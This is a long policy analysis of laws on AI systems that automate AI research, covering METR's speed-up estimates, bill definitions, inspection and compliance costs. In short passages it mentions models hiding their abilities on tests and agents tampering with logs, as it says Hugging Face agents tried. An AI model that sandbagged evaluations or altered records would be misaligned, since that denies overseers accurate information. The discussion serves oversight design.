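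METR also lists reasons its overall estimate could be wrong, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer ones. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated a model's practical effects.

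METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. But its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the finding.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because of the redactions. Anthropic could remove anything not already public from the report of about 100 pages, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the missing material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to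 go faster. The worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models.

The result also concerns research in which people still take part. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. A doubling of speed under those conditions is weak evidence about *r*, which describes what would happen once people no longer took part. AI assistance could give research a large one-off boost without continuing to accelerate it.

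### What Anthropic has said about its own speed

Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up have risen quickly. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less confident of this, partly because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, thezvi writes, and the card for Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7. METR arrived at 1.9 on the index because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

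In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. According to KSL, METR later compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Decoder reports that in March 2026, the median answer among 130 staff was that Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, which Anthropic considers somewhat too high. By October, users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treats these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence.

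Amdahl's law shows how both kinds of figure could be roughly right. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go only about twice as fast. People also tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the real effect of AI is about the same as having staff work 1.55 times faster.

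Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic could dispute that in good faith, because the speedup could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

### What researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that automated research would amplify every other risk. Seventeen of the 25 feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

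Many of the same people doubted that progress would explode. Sixteen raised technical constraints, most often computing power, though only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said sceptics had often been wrong about progress that people inside the companies had watched happen, and sceptics said companies have an incentive to impress investors.

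The participants disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One worried that a limit could be set too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. Another thought AI might pass a chosen threshold without much happening, making the limit look silly in hindsight. According to the paper's abstract, almost all the participants favoured transparency, but in the detailed results only five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often saying so without being asked.

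These numbers can't represent the whole field. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues recruited many of them because they had worked on self-improving AI. The interviews also took place before the rapid automation of 2026, which might have changed some minds in either direction.

More evidence may not produce agreement. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) could not agree whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains that they started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same data differently. For example, if agents took over 90% of a company's research and its progress only doubled, one expert would conclude that the remaining human tasks were a lasting bottleneck, while another would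 expect a sudden jump once AI could do those as well. CSET warns that an intelligence explosion may therefore be hard to detect in advance or rule out, but still recommends collecting better data.

### Which findings would favour each position

Preparing without imposing limits would look best if *r* turned out to be below 1, or if experiments had to get larger as training runs did. Full automation would then speed up progress for a while, but the speedup would fade. Governments would still need to move faster than usual, because at twice the earlier pace, three years' worth of progress would happen in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

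The case for mandatory reporting is strong while these questions remain open, because companies hold most of the data that could answer them. The case would weaken if released models proved a reliable guide to internal ones, but so far they have not. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Taking the unreleased models into account makes a lasting acceleration look much more likely.

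Evidence that companies misjudge their own progress would strengthen the case for independent evaluation. METR's two criticisms of Anthropic are such evidence, but they concern only one company, which invited the scrutiny.

A speed limit would be most useful if *r* were moderately above 1 and safety research could not keep up without extra time. A waiting period would also have more effect as research accelerated. In the earlier example, the older model worked two-thirds as fast as the newest one, so a 60-day wait lengthened a 120-day cycle by a sixth. If the newest model could build its successor in 40 days, the older one would need 60, and the same wait would lengthen the cycle by half.

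Justifying a ban would take evidence that AI progress would accelerate very quickly and that safety methods could not keep up. If *r* stayed at 1.5 and nothing else slowed research, the eighth doubling of efficiency would begin about a year and a half after full automation and take 27 days. A 60-day model evaluation that began then would end after efficiency had doubled at least twice more. But nobody can observe fully automated research until it happens, which is what a ban is meant to prevent. Supporters would therefore have to persuade Congress with estimates as uncertain as today's.

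## Can government define, detect and police self-improvement?

Strong evidence that AI progress was accelerating would not be enough for a government to act. A law would also have to specify which research it covered, and officials would have to be able to find that research inside a company. Ben Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that current proposals for a ban adequately define recursive self-improvement. He asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline (the series of programs that turns raw data into a finished model) would count, and whether it would matter if the agent ran the experiments and selected the best results.

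### One case under the main proposals

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make training more efficient. The agent proposes 20 changes to the pipeline, tests each on a small model and selects the best. The engineer approves that change, and the company uses it to train its next frontier model. This is AL4 on the automation scale.

Khanna has apparently not introduced his bill, so the best guides to its wording are his remarks on NBC's *Meet the Press*, which IANS reported, and Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Casar described his bill in a statement that Orlando Advocate reprinted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarises Casar's bill differently. It also summarises frameworks from Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan,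 both Democrats.

| Proposal | Operative phrase | Does it cover the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna's ban | "AI that can train itself"; "without human input" | Probably not, because the engineer sets the task and approves the result |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" (Casar); "the ability to accelerate AI research and development" (Crowell & Moring) | Unclear under Casar's wording; yes under the law firm's |
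| El-Sayed's ban | "AI systems themselves design more capable AI systems" | Arguably, since the agent designed part of one |
| Cantwell's incident reports | "unsafe recursive self-improvement" | Only if somebody judges the change unsafe |
| Moran's incident reports | "unprompted" acceleration or automation of AI research | No, because the engineer asked for it |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | How far the developer used AI to build a model, including without human review | Yes, if CAISI asks and the developer has signed a testing agreement |
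| FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | "imminent catastrophic risk" | No, though a verifier could examine the work |
| California SB 53 | "use it extensively internally" | It covers use of the model in general but not this change |
| Amodei's speed limit | Using a new frontier model to improve future models | Yes, during the waiting period |

The scope of Khanna's ban would depend on whether approval counts as human input. On an ordinary reading it does, so a company could comply by having one engineer approve hundreds of changes a week, each with a click. If a court decided that human input meant actually directing the work, the ban could cover much of the work that agents already lead.

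The phrase in Crowell & Moring's summary concerns what a system can do, regardless of how the company uses it. A model that can accelerate AI research would qualify even if the engineer checked every line of its code, or if a customer used it only to write accounting software. That wording would cover the engineer's case, but also many products already on sale.

Lorica distinguishes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process of making further improvements. This distinction is sound in theory but hard to apply to a single change. A change by the agent that cuts the cost of one training run by 5% looks bounded. But if it also makes the next model a better researcher, it is part of a self-improvement loop, and the engineer may not know this until that model is in use.

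Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by regulating an act that leaves a record. For example, a law could apply whenever a model writes or selects a change to the training of a frontier model. This would always cover the intended cases, but it would also cover trivial edits, making it far too broad for a ban with prison sentences. It could work for a record-keeping duty, which is a small burden when the change is harmless. A ban needs a narrower definition, and the narrower it is, the more easily a company can stay just outside it.

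### What could trigger the rules

**Training computation** is the easiest trigger to check, because officials can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But it excludes the computing power used to run a model after training, which is most of what research agents use. A company could use 30,000 copies of a model trained just below the threshold to develop a successor, and cross the threshold only when it trained the successor.

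A company's revenue shows whether it can afford to comply, but not whether it is dangerous. Congress could cover well-funded laboratories with no sales by requiring audits from companies that exceed either the revenue or the spending threshold in the FRONTIER Act, instead of only those that exceed both.

**Measured research ability** is much closer to the activity that worries people. But the result depends on the test, and a model may do far better with the company's own research tools than with an evaluator's. The model may also hide its ability. Even an accurate score shows only what a model can do, so a company that kept a capable model out of its research would face the same rules as one that let the model run all of it.

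**The share of work automated** depends on how the company counts. Suppose agents lead 60 of 100 research tasks, but those 60 are short and would have taken only 20% of the staff's time. The share is 60% by number of tasks but 20% by time, so a company facing a 50% limit would count by time.

Many supporters of limits ultimately care about **the speed of progress**, but officials would learn it last. METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's data and still could not say firmly whether the pace of progress there had doubled, so a limit set at double the earlier pace would be hard to enforce. More chips could also speed up progress even if AI did the same amount of research.

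A law could use these measures for different purposes. Computing power or spending could determine which companies must report, and a test of research ability could determine when an outside evaluation must begin. A jump in automation or speed could prompt an inspection instead of an automatic limit. Companies would then have less reason to manipulate the figures, and inspectors could find out what caused the jump.

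### What an inspector could check

An inspector with legal access could reconstruct most of the pipeline case. The inspector could use access records to find out which agent wrote the change, which version of the model it ran on, and when the engineer approved it. If the engineer had approved 300 changes in four hours, or one every 48 seconds, the approvals would be a formality.

Computing logs would show how many experiments the agent ran and how large they were. The inspector could compare the total computing recorded in the logs with the capacity of the company's chips, its electricity use and its cloud bills. A company would find it much harder to falsify all of these than its own logs.

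Interviews would show what the records mean. The inspector could ask the engineer to explain the change, then ask a colleague separately how often anyone rejects an agent's proposal. If the two accounts differed, the inspector could recheck the records of rejected changes.

Inspectors would still have to take the company's word for some important facts. A log can show that 5,000 chips ran for three days, but not why. If the law exempted safety research, a company could label ordinary research as safety research, and only someone who understood the experiment could object. Inspectors might also never learn of computing power that an affiliate rented abroad, or of a model that the company left off its list.

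The agents might interfere with the evidence too, as the Hugging Face agents tried to do. Companies could send a copy of every log to a separate store that neither their agents nor their research staff can alter. Inspectors would still have to check that the copying began at the source, because a log falsified before it was copied would also be false in the separate store.

Security rules would be easier to police than self-improvement. Lorica supports concrete requirements for training environments, such as monitoring for unauthorised agent activity and regularly reassessing security controls. OpenAI's measures include cutting off live internet access and adding several layers of isolation. An inspector could test these by trying to break out of the environment, without having to decide whether the work inside it was recursive self-improvement.

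Public use of a model would not replace such checks. Some proposals would require a company to deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it for internal research. Lorica points out that customers may never encounter the risks that arise when the model has access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems.

### The critique of OpenAI's blueprint

In the most detailed examination of how a federal system would work, Fatima Faisal Khan critiques OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law provision by provision. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, published her annotated critique on 18 June 2026. It has the same main title as OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

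Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, and certified assessors would periodically examine each large developer's internal deployments and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Khan's main objection is that there is no accepted way to measure either self-improvement or loss of control. The evaluations, reports and audits depend on such measurements, so they cannot bind a company until an accepted method exists.

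Khan also worries about who would create the benchmark. CAISI would formally write the methods, but it would develop them with the companies and rely on figures they supplied. Because the benchmark determines what counts as dangerous, a neutral law could in practice let the industry set its own rules. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but she wants it to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final decision on their content.

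Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. If developers submitted five models and CAISI could evaluate only three in time, the other two could reach the public without an evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

Khan's criticism of redactions applies to almost any reporting law. A developer would write its own safety framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact. The annual audit would check compliance with the framework but not whether the report was complete. She would have companies file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator and let an adjudicator settle disputes over what the public may see.

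Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws long before the federal system works. OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this, because it would introduce CAISI's duties gradually and displace state laws only with a federal framework "in place". But a framework can be enacted years before it has working methods or qualified assessors. Congress could delay the override until CAISI has completed a set number of evaluations.

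### Expertise, pay and clearances

Khan reads an early House draft of what became the FRONTIER Act as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. With that budget, she expects CAISI's main shortage to be staff, because testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Special hiring rules could help CAISI recruit faster, but its salaries would still be lower than what the companies pay.

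CAISI would have to recruit partly from those companies, so Khan wants waiting periods between jobs and rules that keep officials off cases involving a former employer.

Some tests also need classified information, for example about biological weapons or foreign cyberattacks. CAISI staff would need security clearances to see it, and other agencies would need a way to send it to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Clearances matter less for inspecting automated research itself, where most of the sensitive information belongs to the company.

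Khan and Lorica disagree about who should assess frontier developers. Khan thinks that, with only about five developers to assess, government assessors might be faster to set up than a new private industry, and more independent. Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire enough experts. He also distrusts assessors paid by the companies, because credit-rating agencies gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. His model is Underwriters Laboratories, an independent body that has long tested how products fail. Private firms could probably pay more than the government, but they would recruit from the same small group of experts.

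Writing the rules could take longer than hiring the staff. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. "Unsafe recursive self-improvement" would be harder to define, because nobody has decades of experience with it, as they do with cyber incidents.

Congress also lacks technical advice of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Max Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding it. Such an office could help lawmakers judge a company's definition of self-improvement, but it would not carry out inspections.

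### A joint committee and the next Congress

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a joint select committee, a temporary panel of senators and representatives, and considers it the best chance for action on automated AI research. AI falls under many existing committees, and a joint panel could agree on a single definition before the House and Senate each wrote their own.

Others want a committee in one chamber. Senators Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, both Democrats, asked Senate leaders in September for a bipartisan select committee. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that the committee Luján proposed would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate existing committees without replacing them. House Democrats were considering their own panel.

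A new committee could also give Congress a reason to wait. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that earlier working groups and committees on AI produced little more than basic proposals and road maps. A joint panel would be more useful if the resolution creating it set a deadline and guaranteed a vote on its bill.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and voters have given them reason to act. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But some of those voters may care mostly about data centres and electricity prices rather than automated research.

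Lawmakers have not agreed on the main elements of a bill, whether to override state laws, or whether to create a Senate committee, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions, one of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans to constrain the pace of AI, and one of pragmatists in both parties to speed up its adoption.

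Trump could veto whatever either coalition passed. Incident reporting and independent evaluation seem most likely to attract enough Republicans, and the FRONTIER Act already has 11 cosponsors from both parties. Kill switches also have a chance, because Trump has said he favours them. Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a Swedish summary of a New York Times report, lists a ban on recursive self-improvement among the proposals in Congress, but the ban's supporters have not settled what it would forbid.

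Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, compares the Senate to a glacier facing a torrent of AI risks. Even quick legislation might come late. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in June 2027 and everyone used all the time allowed, independent verification would begin around December 2028. Some leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect their research to be fully automated by then.

### Slowing every company but one

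A government with the power to stop dangerous research can also use it to choose which company wins. Under the FRONTIER Act, a commerce secretary who wanted to help one developer might suspend its competitors' models and ignore similar risks at the favoured company. A 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final one would last 135 days, longer than the 120 days a company needed to build a new model in the earlier illustration of a speed limit.

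Officials can already put pressure on a single developer, as they did with the June export restrictions that affected Anthropic. Those restrictions do not prove favouritism, but they show that blocking an AI law would not remove the danger of it. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, which would leave much to one person's judgement. A statute with clear limits could leave less room for abuse than there is now.

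For ordinary rules, Khan points to the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes federal agencies consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding requirement. Emergency orders cannot wait for months of consultation. The FRONTIER Act instead makes them expire unless the secretary makes a new finding. A prompt court hearing would help protect against bad-faith findings.

These safeguards work better against unfair action than against unfair inaction. A company can challenge an order that stops its research, but would find it much harder to make the government issue the same order against a rival. Congress could require the agency to record every case in which a developer crosses a trigger and, when it doesn't act, to tell both parties' leaders in Congress why.

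Companies may also try to use the rules against their competitors. A developer that helped write the benchmark could push for a trigger that its competitors would reach first. Khan raises a related concern about OpenAI's request for legal certainty when developers collaborate on safety, which she interprets as a request for antitrust protection. Sharing warnings about attacks has good precedents, but companies could use the same channel to coordinate releases and keep newcomers out, so she wants narrow limits on what they may discuss.

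Separating the technical finding from the decision to act would make abuse harder. Evaluators whom the secretary could not dismiss would report whether a model had crossed the line, and the secretary would decide how to respond. CAISI lacks that independence now because its staff have been answering to the White House.

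## What the instruments cost domestic developers

Even fairly applied rules burden developers, who have to pay people to write safety frameworks, answer officials and prepare for audits. Developers also lose time when they must wait for an assessment or stop work. Outsiders who inspect their research might leak its secrets. And if companies don't know what the rules will be in two years, they will find it harder to decide whether to build a data centre or begin a long project.

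The five positions impose these costs in very different proportions.

| Position | Paperwork and staff | Delay | Exposure of secrets | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very low, because taxpayers pay for most of it | None, apart from voluntary testing | Low | High, because binding rules may still come |
| Mandatory reporting | Low to moderate | Almost none | Moderate, especially for figures on computing power | Moderate, because reports could later trigger limits |
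| Independent evaluation | Moderate to high | Days to months if it must precede internal use | High, because assessors see models and records | Moderate, because much depends on the assessor's judgement |
| Speed limit | Low for a fixed wait, higher for a safety threshold | The main cost | Moderate | Low for a fixed wait, higher if officials can extend it |
| Prohibition | Low for work that stops, higher for licences | Indefinite | Moderate under licensing | High, because the definition and the end date are unclear |

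Winter and Bullock argue that preparation would place only negligible burdens on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear the real cost. They are probably right about paperwork and delay, but preparation also leaves companies uncertain about what the government will do next. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI since 2017, and fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer cannot plan for all of these bills, but it could plan around a fixed waiting period, even though the wait would slow its research more.

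### What the published estimates cover

Official analyses mostly count what a law will cost the government. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that the bill would cost the Department of Justice $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Neither it nor the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the final analysis before the bill passed, estimated what developers would spend. The Senate analysis repeated the Justice Department's figures even though the legislature had by then moved incident reporting to a different agency.

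New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new oversight office. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, divides that cost among them in proportional shares but gives no dollar amount. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* counts about five to eight companies under SB 53, which has the same revenue threshold as New York's law. If New York's office cost $2 million a year, as in California, and those companies split it equally, each would pay roughly $250,000 to $400,000.

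The only official estimate of how much work compliance would take developers seems to come from the Biden administration's unfinished reporting rule. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies that had to report, and it expected between zero and 15 such companies. At $200 an hour, a generous guess at the cost of skilled staff, the whole industry would have spent $1 million a year. Even if one company did all of that work, it would cost 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which most state duties begin.

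That estimate may be too low. The department would have followed each company's notification with detailed questions on training, security and test results, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* warns that compliance estimates are notoriously unreliable. Its author asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours needed under this rule and under new Californian privacy provisions. According to the version of the article on LessWrong, they consistently predicted a much heavier burden. But the chatbots had no record of what compliance with an unfinished rule took, so their estimates mainly show how uncertain the official number is.

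The most detailed private estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which calculated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the EU's duties for general-purpose models. It assumed that a company would need five extra staff for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and that the evaluation would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation. It then added the costs of outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

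The group compared these costs with the total investment in each model, including the full price of the chips. A company can use the same chips for many models, so the last column below shows the costs as a share of investment when only a tenth of the hardware cost is counted for each model.

| Training computation | Compliance cost per model | Total investment | Share of total investment | Share with a tenth of hardware costs |
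|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | €1.0 million | €457 million | 0.22% | 1.2% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1.4 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% | 0.6% |

The Future Society favours stricter rules and calls its figures back-of-the-envelope calculations. It also priced only one round of evaluation per model, although developers constantly change their internal models. But repeating both evaluations of the largest model every month for a year would cost about €12.7 million, still well under 1% of the original investment. The finding that paperwork and testing cost little compared with training is therefore fairly robust for the biggest developers.

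Illinois's annual audits might cost more, though nobody seems to have published an official figure. Dean Ball roughly guesses that the audit fee would be below 0.1% of revenue, which is less than $500,000 for the smallest company that needs an audit. His guess doesn't include the company's own staff time.

Developers already do much of this work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the safety measures in a draft of the EU code with public documents from more than a dozen companies, and found existing practices relevant to those measures. A company that already tests its models pays only for what the law adds. But it also loses the freedom to drop a once-voluntary practice when a competitor gets close, and that freedom could be worth more than the cost of the paperwork.

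### What delay would cost

No one appears to have published an estimate of what a waiting period or a ban would cost a developer, but the FRONTIER Act's thresholds allow a rough calculation. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months, an average of about $9 million a day.

If the previous model works two-thirds as fast as the newest one, as in the earlier illustration, a 60-day wait sets research back by 20 days. For a company just above the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold, that delay equals about $180 million of development spending per generation. A suspension that stopped all of the company's research for 135 days would equal about $1.2 billion, and a year-long pause would equal $3.3 billion.

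These figures measure spending, not lost profit. A company could rent out idle chips or use them to serve customers, so it would not waste the whole amount, but a company that lost customers to a rival during a suspension could lose more than it had spent. Even so, one 60-day wait would cost more than a hundred times as much as the assessment that the Future Society priced for its largest model. Developers' objections to the burden of regulation therefore have force mostly when a rule makes them wait.

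The harm to a developer also depends on whether its domestic competitors have to wait too. A company that has to stop alone can lose customers to them. If all of them stop for the same 60 days, none gains on the others, and more of the harm falls on customers, who get better models later. Under a waiting period like Amodei's, a developer could still sell its newest model during the wait, so customers would notice nothing at first. But if each later generation took 20 days longer to build, the third would reach customers two months late.

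The cost of exposed secrets is even harder to estimate. If an auditor leaked one American company's training method to another, the first would lose an advantage and the second would gain one, so the country's AI industry as a whole might lose little. The industry would lose more if the method leaked to a foreign rival. In either case, developers might invest less in new methods if they expected them to leak.

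### Evidence from labour and privacy law

The best-known studies of regulation and innovation concern much smaller companies. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French firms, which become subject to many labour rules when they reach 50 employees. They found that firms just below that size were less likely to innovate than the pattern across other firm sizes would predict. These firms also increased their innovation less when demand for their products grew, apparently because expanding would bring them under the rules. The rules discouraged incremental innovation much more than radical inventions.

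The study shows that a threshold can discourage growth, but frontier AI companies face different incentives. A French firm hiring its fiftieth employee takes on duties that are large for its size. For an AI company passing $500 million in revenue, the new duties might cost a few million dollars, or less than 1% of its revenue, which is a weak reason to stop growing. A computing threshold is easier to avoid, since a developer could stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations and work on more efficient methods instead.

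Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives stronger reason for concern about small developers. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied Google's app store before and after the law took effect in 2018. Many apps disappeared, and developers introduced far fewer new ones. Janssen and colleagues argue that some of the missing apps would have become popular, because nobody can predict which apps will succeed. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States over the same period, and found that European technology companies received fewer investments and less money after the law took effect.

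The GDPR applies to a two-person app company as well as to Google, whereas the state AI laws place most of their duties on a handful of large developers. The GDPR evidence is therefore of little use for estimating the effect of SB 53 on OpenAI. It is much more relevant to a law with no minimum company size, or one whose duties pass down to every business that builds on a frontier model. The investment study also measured short-run effects, and some investors may only have delayed investing until the rules became clearer.

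### Start-ups and open-weight developers

SB 53 imposes little burden on smaller companies, though its supporters told the California Senate that it would impose none. A start-up that trains a frontier model but falls below the revenue threshold has little to do beyond reporting critical incidents and publishing a short transparency report. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of the bill, puts the cost of a training run at the computing threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, too much for an early-stage start-up.

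A fixed computing threshold will become easier to reach, though. If the price of computing halved every two years, a run that costs $80 million today would cost $20 million in four years. The revenue threshold would still protect most start-ups from paperwork, but a ban or pause based only on computing power would cover more and more of them.

Start-ups that build products on other companies' models are more exposed to suspensions than to compliance costs. Compliance costs of a few million dollars would barely affect what a large developer charges them. But a start-up that depends on one model could lose its product for months if the government suspended that model. The start-up could reduce this risk by designing its software to work with several models, at some extra expense.

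Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to run or modify. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, argues that open-source projects do not fit traditional ideas of ownership, so reporting duties could burden them disproportionately. The proposed federal rule would have required developers to report who owned and possessed a model's weights. This would be harder for developers that have published their weights than for companies that keep theirs private, because they cannot know who has a copy.

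Rules that depend on withdrawing a model work poorly for open-weight models. A developer can stop its own research agents after a suspension order, but it cannot retrieve copies of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Lawmakers could respond by requiring more testing before publication, which would delay open-weight developers more than companies that can correct a model after release.

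The instruments differ in how they treat developers who modify open models. New York's definition of a frontier developer requires the company itself to have used, or to intend to use, more than the threshold amount of computing power, so a start-up that slightly adjusts somebody else's large model would probably not be covered. The Sanders and Casar pause would forbid modifying or fine-tuning any covered system, which would stop that start-up entirely.

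### Do the rules protect incumbents?

The Future Society's figures support part of this claim. Its largest model uses a hundred times as much computation as its smallest, but compliance costs are less than twice as high. As a share of investment, these costs are about 19 times as high for the smaller developer as for the larger one.

But the existing laws are designed to exclude most of the companies that would suffer from this. According to the policy institute interface, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice should cover only 5 to 15 providers at a time. Trade groups that represent large technology companies, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed SB 53. Their opposition is weak evidence that the industry is not using regulation to protect itself, since such groups oppose many laws and some leading AI developers want regulation.

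The claim is strongest for licences and mandatory outside evaluation. Suppose there are four qualified evaluators and the largest developers book all of them for a year. A new company that needs an assessment before it can proceed would have to wait, however good its model was. Congress could prevent this by reserving some evaluation capacity for new entrants or, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, by suspending the requirement when no evaluator is available.

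A waiting period would mostly hold back the leader. Reporting falls in between. It costs too little to keep out a serious competitor, but if reports are poorly protected, the largest companies could learn what a smaller one is working on.

### Costs that regulation could prevent

Some rules could save developers money by preventing incidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face break-in and had to stop again in September. For a company spending about $9 million a day on development, a complete two-week stop would be equivalent to about $128 million, enough to pay for dozens of the assessments that the Future Society priced. OpenAI's August pause was only partial, however, and an inspection might not have prevented the break-in. Preventing a few incidents would cover the cost of an audit, but nobody has published figures on how many such rules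 would prevent, so the saving remains speculative.

Customers might also trust an independently tested model more. Lorica thinks credible assessments could help technology executives compare models and help insurers judge risk. He doubts that an insurance market would work yet, because insurers have little historical data on AI failures and it is often unclear whether the developer or the company using the model is to blame. Incident reports could gradually supply that data if insurers could see at least anonymised versions.

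A clear national standard would mainly reduce uncertainty. For *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) interviewed technology executives, members of Congress and congressional staff, and analysed 150 AI bills. They conclude that government and industry could agree on standards and create a private market for audits, which would make the rules more predictable. This seems likely if the standards stay fairly stable, but if officials revised them every few months, companies would have more paperwork and nothing to plan around.

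### Design choices that lower the cost

Small details in New York's law can reduce paperwork for developers. A developer that puts the required information in a system card, which it would probably publish anyway, does not need a separate transparency report. Developers can redact trade secrets from public documents if they explain why and keep the originals for five years. The law also creates no right for private individuals to sue over violations, so a minor mistake should not lead to hundreds of lawsuits.

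Strong confidentiality rules would reduce the risk to secrets but not eliminate it. Under the proposed federal rule, officials could have published a company's answers only if the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies, though the reports stay exempt from public records requests. Each agency that holds a report is another possible target for spies, so governments should probably share reports only with agencies that need them.

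A safe harbour lets a company satisfy a vague duty by taking specified steps. The EU's code of practice does this for the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. CSET explains that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", so following the code counts as evidence that they have met the Act's requirements. This should make compliance more predictable, but Meta still refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties and complaining that the code went far beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A safe harbour saves money only if companies believe its requirements are narrower and clearer than the law behind it. It can also protect companies that follow outdated practices, so regulators would have to revise the steps as models changed.

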